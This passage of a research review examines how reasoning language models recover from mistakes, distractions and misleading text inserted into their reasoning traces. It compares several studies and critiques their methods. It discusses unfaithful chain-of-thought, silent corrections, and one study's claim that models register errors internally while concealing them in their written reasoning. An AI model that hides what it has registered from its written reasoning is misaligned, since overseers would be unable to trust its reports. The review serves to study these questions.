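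Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy more, and the worst cases were among the strongest models. EXAONE-Deep-32B was right 99.3% of the time after an early wrong step, but only 48.7% of the time after an early sentence that opened a trace on another topic, such as "Okay, so I need to consider" followed by a remark on bias in machine learning. On the science problems, it was right 51.6% of the time after such a sentence. QwQ-32B's accuracy after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph fell from 84.7% when the insertion came at the 10% mark to 76.5% at the 90% mark. Later insertions usually do less damage, and nobody has explained this exception. Averaging over models and interventions hides both exceptions, which are the results closest to what the other two studies found.

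### Long misleading openings

Yang and colleagues gave their models a much larger amount of misleading text, and inserted it before the models had written anything. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some experiments also included three sizes each of EXAONE Deep and s1.1, a family fine-tuned to write reasoning traces. The questions ranged from school science to competition mathematics and programming.

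Without inserted passages, all five distilled models scored above 70%, and the larger ones scored higher. All four kinds of unhelpful passage lowered these scores, but vague rambling lowered them less than full-length passages of the other three kinds. The largest loss was 92% of normal accuracy, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 6%.

Yang and colleagues tested the unrelated reasoning at full length and cut to 10%, 33% and 66% of that length. The two smallest distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, coped better as the passage got shorter. Unexpectedly, the larger models benefited less, so that after the 10% version the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The small models' advantage was weaker at 33% and 66%, and with the whole passage all sizes did about equally badly. In the other two families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones after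 short passages, or did worse.

Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after its reasoning was started with a short unrelated passage. In 28 of them, the model continued the passage's line of reasoning, although the larger models could almost always tell that such a passage was irrelevant when asked directly. In the other two, it returned to the right question and then made its own mistake. Almost all of these failures were therefore answers to the wrong question, and the mathematics or science in them may be correct.

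When the inserted passage is a wrong solution to the right question, returning to the question is not enough for the model to recover. The passage works through the problem and ends with a definite answer, so the model has to reject that answer and solve the question again. The questions in this part of the test are also harder than average, because Yang and colleagues had to drop many of the easy ones. Both probably contribute to the large losses, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

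### Distractions at different points of the trace

Li and Goyal used unrelated reasoning too, but they inserted it at five different points, which shows how much the position matters. On the easier set of 200 mathematics questions, the average recovery rate of the fifteen models was 74.9%. On programming questions, fourteen of the models averaged 59.1%. The best and the worst models on mathematics were very far apart:

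| Model | Start | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 33.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 18.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Average of all fifteen | 55.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 74.9 |

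Distractions at the very start did by far the most harm. The average rose by 21 points between the start and the 20% mark, and by only 4 points over the rest of the trace. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B were exceptions, following distractions more than half the time at every position. Each model's figure at each position is a multiple of 0.5, so it probably comes from 200 continuations, which would give a margin of error of up to 7 points either way. Differences between neighbouring positions late in the trace are mostly too small to interpret, but the drop at the start is too large to be sampling error.

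Li and Goyal also tested whether it matters that the distractions came from the tested model. When they took the distractions from other models, the average recovery rate was 74.4%, almost the same as before. AM-Thinking-32B scored 33.9% and QwQ-32B 77.8%. R1-Qwen-1.5B changed the most, improving from 60.6% to 68.8%.

Starting from text that another model wrote does not by itself stop these models from reaching the right answer. Li and Goyal's companion test gave the fifteen models part of a stronger model's reasoning about the right question. Each model then reached the right answer at least 98% of the time on questions it could already solve every time. R1-Qwen-32B scored 98.3%, against 21.0% when the opening concerned a different question. Some of the helpful openings already contained the answer, which may have raised the scores.

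A distraction at the start removes the model's own first paragraph, which usually restates the question. Li and Goyal suspected that later reasoning depends on this restatement even though the question stays in the context, so they repeated the test with the original first paragraph kept. Recovery at the start rose from 55.9% to 84.5% on average, and from 21.0% to 74.5% for R1-Qwen-32B. Over all positions, the average rose from 74.9% to 86.2%. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B improved by more than 20 points but stayed below 60%. Li and Goyal write that every other model averaged above 83.5%, but QwQ-32B scored 79.0% in their own results, slightly less than it scored without the first paragraph.

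This experiment supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. They did not try keeping a genuine opening that leaves out the question, so some other feature of the first paragraph could be responsible. The results at later positions are also hard to explain. By the 20% mark, a trace normally contains its own first paragraph, so a rule that keeps this paragraph should change very little. Yet LIMO-32B gained 28.5 points there, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 at the 80% mark, both well outside the margin of error. The second run may have differed from the first in some other way, such as which distractions it used or where the kept paragraph was placed.

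### Why the same models score so differently

Several models, including QwQ-32B, R1-Qwen-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, appear in more than one study. Their trained parameters are identical across studies, so the disagreement in results must come from differences in the tests.

The kind of passage inserted explains much of the difference between the two studies. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by inserting different passages at the same points in the same traces. EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 99.3% after an early wrong step and 48.7% after an early unrelated sentence. A wrong step still concerns the right question, and a model that continues from it will return to the problem's conditions within a few lines. An unrelated opening gives the model a different task that is internally consistent. Von Recum and colleagues mostly inserted small errors or meaningless interruptions, while Li and Goyal inserted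 only the beginnings of other tasks, so a lower average in Li and Goyal's study is to be expected.

The position of the insertion is the next largest factor, and QwQ-32B gives the clearest comparison. In von Recum and colleagues' test, it scored 89.0% and 87.7% after an unrelated sentence at the 70% and 90% marks. In Li and Goyal's, it scored 88.5% and 91.0% after an unrelated passage at the 60% and 80% marks. These late scores are similar, but the early ones differ widely, with 96.6% at the 10% mark in the first test and 53.0% at the start in the second. Both studies varied the position directly, so its effect within each is well established.

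The position of the insertion may also explain the gap between studies, but this is an inference, because von Recum and colleagues never inserted anything before the model's first words and Yang and colleagues never inserted anything after them. For R1-Qwen-32B, comparing only late insertions closes most of the gap but not all of it. The model scored 98.9% after a late unrelated sentence and about 90% after a late unrelated passage.

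Losing the restated question may also help explain EXAONE-Deep-32B's bad result. In the example von Recum and colleagues print, the text up to the 30% mark is only a few short paragraphs, so the 10% mark falls at about the end of the first one, which restates the problem. When they insert an unrelated sentence, it replaces the last step they keep. In a trace this short, inserting it at the 10% mark would therefore remove the restatement and put the model in almost the same situation as in Li and Goyal's test at the start. But losing the restatement can't be sufficient, because a Wikipedia paragraph replaces the same step and EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 93.2% after it. A plausible cause is the combination of losing the restatement and reading a sentence that announces a new task in the form in which these traces usually open, but nobody has tested this.

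The effect of an inserted passage's length has been easier to study within one experiment than across the three studies, because their passages also differ in kind and position.

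## Why do models leave uncorrected the mistakes they can recognise?

A model that follows an unrelated passage to a wrong answer can often tell, when asked, that the passage has nothing to do with the question. Yang and colleagues measured this separately from recovery by giving their five distilled models a question with one of the unhelpful passages and asking for a yes-or-no judgement of the passage. The prompt named the fault to look for. For an unrelated passage, it asked whether the passage had solved this question or a different one, and for a wrong solution, whether the passage had solved the question correctly. It also told the models not to solve the question themselves, but they often did, so the experimenters prefilled the first words of the trace to make them start by judging the passage.

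The models identified most of the vague, unrelated and misdirecting passages, and the larger models did better. They had more trouble with wrong solutions to the right question, which all five identified far less often than they solved the same questions from scratch. They were also much better at approving correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. A model that continues from a wrong solution may therefore not recognise it as wrong. It is harder to explain why the large models followed unrelated passages, which they identified almost perfectly.

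Models that followed the unrelated passages inserted into their reasoning still checked their work. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the 70-billion-parameter model re-examined its reasoning at least once, but it checked only steps within the unrelated problem. In 16 of the 30 successes, its check went back to the original question. In one of these, it noted that the question was about number theory, not geometry. In these readings, success depended on what the model re-examined, but they cover only one model and short unrelated passages.

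A model can also recover from errors that it is poor at locating. Von Recum and colleagues asked several models to find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution. QwQ-32B found it in 66.9% of logical deduction problems, 66.7% of bracket-matching problems and 53.2% of word-sorting problems. But on their own logic problems, which include logical deduction and bracket matching, QwQ-32B almost always reached the right answer after a wrong step was inserted. The comparison is loose because every model had already solved the problems used in the recovery test. Still, a model can redo the work without finding the error, so identifying an error is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for recovery.

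### The same error in two places

The identification test and the recovery test differ in several ways. In the identification test, the passage is in the user's message, and the model is asked for a judgement and told what kind of fault to look for. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the recovery test, telling the model that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes and that it should try to spot them. Accuracy changed by between −5 and +2 points. But the instruction was general and did not mention that the reasoning might concern a different question.

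*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varies only where an error appears. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer to it, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply prefilled with the same wrong answer. In the paper's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 and explained why when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply immediately after the 3.

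Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply. On a set of school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on that set is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%.

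The benchmark has three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as an incorrect next letter of the alphabet. The second has 1,313 school word problems with solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with solutions in which a language model made a genuine mistake. Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning trace, including some reasoning models with their reasoning switched off. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Four of the models averaged 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems, so the effect is not limited to mathematics. It also persisted when Tsui sampled answers with more randomness or, on the hardest set, allowed four times as many tokens.

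Few closed models let users prefill a reply, so Tsui could test only two of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had one of 41.4%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial wrong answers when they came from the user, but 42.7% when they were in its own reply.

Given these figures, ignorance alone can't explain the failures, since the models could evidently work out that 1 + 1 is 2. But this doesn't establish that the models recognised the error in the user's message and overlooked it in their own reply. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, a model can solve the question from scratch without locating the mistake. When it is in the model's own reply, that reply may look finished, so that the most probable next token is the one that ends the message. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of the error's attribution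 from that of its position in the conversation, because the two always change together, and so makes no claim about the effect of authorship alone.

A ratio also doesn't show how often the model succeeds in either place. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a blind spot of 89%, close to its 97% on the word problems. But on the hardest set it was right only 18.1% of the time even when the error came from the user, so for most of those questions there is no evidence that it could have corrected the error.

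Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply than when it came from the user. R1-Llama-70B, the model whose 30 failures Yang and colleagues read, was right on 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it came from the user. On the hardest set, it was right 65.6% and 62.5% of the time. Smaller reasoning models can still have a large gap. On the trivial questions, R1-Llama-8B was right 46.2% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 90.6% when it came from the user.

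In Yang and colleagues' test, the larger model followed unrelated passages in its own trace to the end, even though it corrects a short error equally well in both places. Whatever causes the blind spot in ordinary models therefore probably doesn't fully explain these failures.

### Mistakes the models made themselves

The benchmark uses supplied errors because the same error has to appear in both the user's message and the model's own reply. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The formula doesn't work for these errors, because accuracy with the error in the model's own reply is zero by definition. Tsui instead put each model's own faulty solution into the user's message and counted how often the model then reached the right answer.

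The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and where the errors came from. In one collection of mathematical errors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 9.9% of 274 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 6.4% of 172. The margins of error are between 3 and 5 percentage points, so the lowest rates are barely distinguishable from zero. All the models in this check have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

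This is far below the 60 to 90% that the 14 models averaged on supplied errors in the user's message. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the collection excludes mistakes that the model repaired as it wrote, and the questions a model gets wrong are harder for it than average. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model could have caught, since a model that fails to correct a mistake in the user's message may be unable to recognise it or may not be paying attention. Even so, these small models failed to correct most of their own mistakes wherever the text appeared. Tsui suggests that passing one model's output to another as input might get round the blind spot. On this evidence, using a second copy of the same small model would catch perhaps one uncorrected mistake in ten.

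### What adding "Wait" changes

A correction cue gives the model no information about the error. It is a word or phrase that usually comes before a second look, and the model continues from it. Tsui added "Wait" directly after the error in the model's own reply. Averaged over the 14 models, the percentages of right answers were:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" | Own reply, then "But" |
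|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| School word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 | 61.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. It also brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2% across the three sets, against 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, against 89.4% with reasoning on.

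The gains in Yang and colleagues' test look much smaller. When they added "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length misdirecting passages, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. The best result for the first two types was still only about half of normal accuracy. Larger models still did no better than smaller ones after short unrelated passages, or did worse.

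Much of the contrast comes from the units. Tsui's 89.3% is a relative reduction in a gap, whereas Yang and colleagues report percentage points of accuracy. In points, Tsui's gains on the three sets are 46, 61 and 30. The 30-point gain, on the only set with real errors in multi-step solutions, is within the range Yang and colleagues found for wrong solutions. Tsui's figure also depends on its baseline, which is performance on errors in the user's message. On the trivial questions, models with the cue did better than this baseline, which makes the blind spot negative and lowers the average. On the harder mathematics, the averages in the table give a remaining blind spot of 19%. Yang and colleagues use a more demanding baseline, accuracy when nothing is inserted.

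The models also differ in how often they write "Wait" unprompted. Ordinary models rarely do, so adding it prompts behaviour that would otherwise be missing. The reasoning models Yang and colleagues studied already wrote such phrases in nearly all the failures the researchers examined, so one more adds little.

The inserted text probably matters as well. A model that thinks again after a short wrong answer has only that answer to re-examine, but after thousands of words on another problem it may well re-examine that other problem. This would explain why the cue helped least with short unrelated passages and vague rambling. Wrong solutions and full-length misdirecting passages end with a definite answer, and after those the cue may help mainly by keeping the model from accepting that answer and stopping.

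Neither experiment measured how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Anyone who wanted to add it routinely would need to know how often this happens, because most steps in a competent model's trace are correct. All of Tsui's questions contain an error, and Yang and colleagues leave for future work whether models re-examine their reasoning when they don't need to.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

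Von Recum and colleagues studied the doubt that models express unprompted, in phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". They used a classifier to label these sentences and compared the effects of seven interventions. Paraphrasing the trace suppressed doubt, shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. The other interventions triggered doubt, and they conclude that doubt helps models recover.

The paper's printed paraphrase of the model's reasoning on the two-digit problem shows how this might happen. The original reasoning opens with "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and includes a question about whether there is a simpler way. The paraphrase opens with the need to find a two-digit number with a certain property, then defines N. It keeps the mathematics but removes the hesitation. Since a model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, it may then express hesitation less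 often, and so check less.

That mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the paraphrases rewrote the whole trace up to the cut and occasionally altered its content. A cleaner test would remove only the expressions of doubt and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

Expressions of doubt are also poor evidence that a model has found a mistake, because they are common even in unaltered traces. In the failures Yang and colleagues report, the model expressed doubt about its arithmetic while solving the wrong problem. Doubt may give a model a chance to recover, but the model still has to check its reasoning against the question.

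### Missing examples of correction in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples on which developers fine-tune ordinary models. These are mostly polished answers, because the people who write or choose them prefer answers without false starts. Tsui counted correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in several public collections of training examples. In five collections for ordinary models, the median example had no markers and the 95th percentile was one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

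Length explains part of this difference. "But" and "However" are common words, so a trace of several thousand words will contain more of them than a short answer, whether or not it corrects anything. The pattern also doesn't hold in one collection, s1K-1.1 (the data for the s1.1 reasoning models), where the median example has no markers either.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, accuracy when the error was in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model is very unlikely to have improved by learning more mathematics. Training also lowered accuracy when the error was in the user's message, from 65.2% to 55.6%, which slightly exaggerates the fall in the blind spot, but most of the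 improvement was real.

The experiment shows that training on traces that contain corrections can reduce the blind spot, but not that missing corrections are its only cause. Training on reasoning traces also teaches a model to keep writing after it has stated an answer, which would reduce the blind spot even if the model learned nothing about errors.

### Whose message the error is in

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Tsui recorded the hidden state at the last token of each error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's reply. The average difference between the two gives the direction in which the hidden state shifts when the same error is moved from the user's message to the model's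 reply.

Tsui then let the models continue from errors in their own replies while shifting the hidden state towards the "user's message" end of that direction. On the word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% with a moderate shift and to 31.4% with a stronger one. Shifts of the same sizes in a random direction left it at 1.9% and 2.8%. The direction came from the word problems alone but also worked on most of the other questions. The stronger shift could also do harm, lowering Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%.

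So the models' internal record of whose message contains the error does affect whether they correct it. But the shift closed only part of the gap, since Llama was right 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it barely moved the hidden states along this direction yet improved accuracy more. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that re-examination tends to follow such words, but leaves testing this to later work.

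### A formal account with serious problems

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical theory of the same effect. An error early in a text disturbs the hidden states that come after it. They represent the combined effect of all the later steps as a matrix and calculate its spectral radius ρ, which is roughly the factor by which the matrix stretches a disturbance if one applies it many times. They claim that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a correction cue works exactly when its strength κ, the relative size of its effect on the hidden state, satisfies

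κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that their threshold for κ is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, but those are the only values for which they predict a blind spot. For Llama-3-8B, they estimate ρ = 1.31, which gives a threshold of −0.13. Since κ can't be negative, every cue should work, however weak. To explain Tsui's result with "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where they predict no blind spot to correct. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold, then state that it must be above it.

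Petrova and Vejsiu's theory doesn't describe Tsui's experiment either. It treats an error from outside as fixed tokens and the model's own error as a disturbance in its hidden states, but Self-Correction Bench inserts both errors as fixed tokens.

The paper's numbers also raise doubts. It gives 64.5% as the starting blind spot across its four text models, the same as Tsui's average over 14 different models. But its own measurements for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. The idea that errors grow or fade as a text continues is reasonable and resembles older work on exposure bias, but the paper gives no good reason to accept its explanation of the blind spot.

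### Signals of error that the text doesn't show

A model's hidden states might contain information that its reasoning has gone wrong even when it writes nothing about the mistake. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state the probability that the answer is wrong. They trained the probe on traces for 100 mathematics problems and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

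On new problems, the probe scored 0.95 for a model with 3 billion parameters. Across nine models, its cross-validation scores on the training problems ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. For R1-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the nine, the probe scored 0.85 on new problems. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, a model averaged 4.55 on its wrong traces and 4.87 on its right ones. In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It multiplied the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5, while the probe put the probability of an error at 0.93.

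Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them in the text. To show that the errors aren't visible in the text, they trained another classifier on the wording of the first step. It scored 0.59, against 0.79 for the probe at the same point. But that classifier only weighs which words occur and can't check a calculation, so it can miss errors that a reader would find by checking, such as a week having 30 days.

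It is also unclear what the probe detects. It scored 0.79 after the first step, often before any mistake could have appeared, which suggests that it partly recognises questions the model is likely to get wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question. In three of the four ordinary models they tabulate, the probe gave wrong traces clearly higher scores, and in the fourth the difference was small. In the reasoning model, right traces scored slightly higher, but only 14 questions had both right and wrong traces. For reasoning models, we don't yet know whether the probe detects mistakes or only hard questions.

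Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to repair the errors:

- Shifting the hidden states away from the error direction as the model wrote raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and in one setting lowered it by 6.
- Sampling twelve traces and picking the one with the lowest error score gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62%. A random pick gave 56%, and a majority vote 75%.
- Asking the model to review and correct its solution lowered accuracy by 3 points when they did it every time. When they did it only for answers that really were wrong, accuracy rose by 1 point.
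- Replacing hidden states in a wrong trace with those from a right one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an even blend of the two lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal reflects errors but doesn't control them. The last experiment is weak support, since splicing together hidden states from two different texts could ruin the output whatever the signal does. One variant, subtracting the error direction, raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 33% to 47%, though they still count this as a failure. All the percentages for that model fit a test of only 15 questions, in which case the gain is two questions.

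The probe's failure to pick good traces is more informative. For 88% of the questions, at least one of the twelve attempts was right, so a probe that could tell right from wrong attempts at the same question should have chosen well. Its choices were little better than chance, which is what we would expect if it mainly measures how difficult the question is.

The results for review agree with Tsui's check on models' own errors. Before review, the smaller model's accuracy was 60% and the larger model's was 70%. Review raised each by 1 point, so the models corrected about one in 40 and one in 30 of their wrong answers, respectively. The prompt asked the model to look for errors without saying that there was one. But fresh attempts at the same questions often succeeded where review failed, so the models were able to get many of these questions right.

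Inserting mistakes could show whether the probe detects mistakes or only question difficulty. An experimenter could take a question that a model solves every time, insert a wrong step into one copy of its trace and a correct step into another, and compare the probe's scores. Because both copies would have the same question, difficulty could not explain a higher score for the wrong step. If the model then continued from the wrong step without correcting it, that would be direct evidence that a model's hidden states can register a mistake that it doesn't mention in its text.

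## Does a right final answer show that the model noticed the mistake?

A model can reach the right answer after an error injection without noticing the error. Take the two-digit problem again, where the correct equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12 and the answer is 64. Suppose an experimenter inserts the wrong equation 500 + N = 9N − 20, which leads to 65, and the model still answers 64. This could happen in at least four ways:

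- The model corrects the mistake explicitly. It writes that the problem says 12, not 20, and solves the equation again.
- The model corrects the mistake silently. Its next line uses 12 without comment, or its trace ends with 65 and the solution it writes afterwards arrives at 64.
- The answer doesn't depend on the trace. The model could have answered 64 directly from the question, perhaps because the same problem was in its training data, and would have done so whatever the trace contained.
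- The model guesses. If the question offers the options 46, 56, 64 and 72, a model that arrives at 65 may pick 64 because it is the closest.

A recovery rate counts all four as successes, but only the explicit correction shows in the text that the model found the mistake. A guess would usually be wrong if the question weren't multiple choice. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, getting it right gives no reason to expect recovery on harder questions that the model can't answer without reasoning.

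### Mistakes as a test of whether the reasoning matters

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first error-injection experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer. They looked in particular for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled.

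Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, tested on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. In the error-injection test, another language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued the trace from there before answering. Both tests measured how often the answer matched the one given after the original trace, whether or not that answer was right. The more often the answers matched, the more likely they thought it was that the reasoning was post-hoc.

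In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question asks what percentage of the population has at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues observed that models often choose the nearest option when their calculated answer is not listed. But the nearest option to 6% here is 7.2%, so a model that always did this would have reached the right answer from the mistaken calculation.

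Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these three, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. A larger model's higher recovery rate on easy questions may therefore be partly because it depends less on its trace.

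In recovery tests, an unchanged right answer counts as a success, whereas Lanham and colleagues counted it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Neither interpretation can be trusted without reading what the model wrote after the mistake. In Lanham and colleagues' error-injection test, a model that noticed the mistake, corrected it in writing and kept its original answer would have appeared to ignore its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem because the model can't correct anything before it answers. But this method can't rule out that a model able to answer without its reasoning still uses it when it is available.

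A changed answer is more informative, because it shows that the inserted text had an effect. In Li and Goyal's test, a distraction at the start of the trace usually led R1-Qwen-32B to a wrong answer, so its answers clearly depended on the trace. Its high score after von Recum and colleagues inserted an early wrong step is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the step or the step may have had little influence on the answer.

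### Recoveries that name the error

The most direct way to separate explicit from silent corrections is to read every continuation. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are ordinary models from 2023 and 2024. For each model, they took 300 correctly answered questions from each of four collections of word problems, after checking by hand that the reasoning was valid. They changed one number in the reasoning, usually by 3 or less, cut the text off there and let the model continue. They also checked that carrying the changed number through would produce a wrong answer, so a right answer could not come from a harmless error. They called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error in its text and unfaithful if it did not.

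All three models recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more explicit corrections and fewer silent ones. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 both made many more silent corrections. Claude 3 Opus also made slightly fewer explicit ones, and Llama 3 slightly more.

Models also recovered more often when the surrounding text looked unreliable. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten non-numeric characters before the error with random ones, recovery rose in all three models, mainly through explicit corrections in GPT-4 and silent ones in the other two. A prompt to notice and fix mistakes changed how often the models mentioned an error more than how often they overcame it. It raised the share of explicit corrections in all three models and generally lowered the share of silent ones, but it affected total recovery much less than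 the random characters did, with no detectable effect in Llama 3.

With GPT-4 alone, they varied how much evidence the text contained for the correct number. In the two-digit problem, the three kinds of error they compared would look like this:

- A copying error writes 11 where the problem has 12. The correct number is still in the question.
- A calculation error writes 8N = 513 instead of 512. The model has to redo the sum to find the correct number.
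- A propagated calculation error writes 513 and then repeats it in a later line, which makes it look more established.

GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones. The rate of explicit corrections followed this pattern closely, while the rate of silent corrections varied less with the type of error. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce explicit and silent corrections.

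A single mechanism could explain some of these results if a model registers every error with some strength, corrects it above a low threshold, and mentions it only above a higher one. Larger errors would then make the model mention some corrections it would otherwise make silently, as happened with GPT-4. This doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which became slightly less likely to mention errors as they grew larger. Claude's results are therefore better evidence than GPT-4's that silent and explicit corrections have separate mechanisms, but it is uncertain how far either model's results apply to models trained to write long traces.

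### Right answers after wrong conclusions

Phan and colleagues found that in some reasoning models, most recoveries happen only in the solution that the model writes after its trace has ended. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Qwen-32B used this sum to calculate that 10 eggs were left, and ended its reasoning with $20. It then wrote a solution in which 3 + 4 = 7 and 9 eggs were left, and gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

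On school word problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a right final answer after their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 55 to 77% of cases. Their reasoning reached the right conclusion in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning overcame the error in 42.7% of cases, and the model gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors, and report a matching signal in the hidden states. A simpler explanation is that the model never detects the error and redoes the sum when it writes the solution, because 3 + 4 is easy. To test whether the models were recalling answers from training, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the word problems with new numbers and settings. The models still gave right answers after wrong conclusions in 49 to 72% of cases, so recall is not the main explanation.

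They also tried several variants to test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. The table shows how often a right answer followed a wrong conclusion, in per cent:

| Variant | Qwen3-4B, word problems | R1-Qwen-32B, word problems | R1-Qwen-32B, harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model continues from the error | 20.1 | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0 | 30.3 | 55.8 |
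| Reasoning closed right after the error | 80.5 | 80.1 | 53.8 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 66.8 | 46.2 |
| Solution has to open with "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2 | 62.6 | 32.2 |

A low rate in this table doesn't necessarily mean poor recovery. The rates fell after "Wait" on the word problems because the models corrected more errors within the trace. When the experimenters closed the reasoning immediately, Qwen3-4B could not correct the error in the trace, and its rate rose to 80.5%.

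The models can recover with the question hidden, but this doesn't show that they detect the error. The corrupted trace still includes the facts that Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and collects 16, so the model can redo the sum from the trace alone. The last variant, which prompts the model to rely on its reasoning, is more informative. Phan and colleagues describe the fall in that variant as slight, but on the harder problems it was more than 20 points for both R1-Qwen-32B and the 14-billion-parameter model, which went from 58.2% to 32.6%. This suggests that many of the silent recoveries came from solving the problem again, which the models did less often when told to build on the trace.

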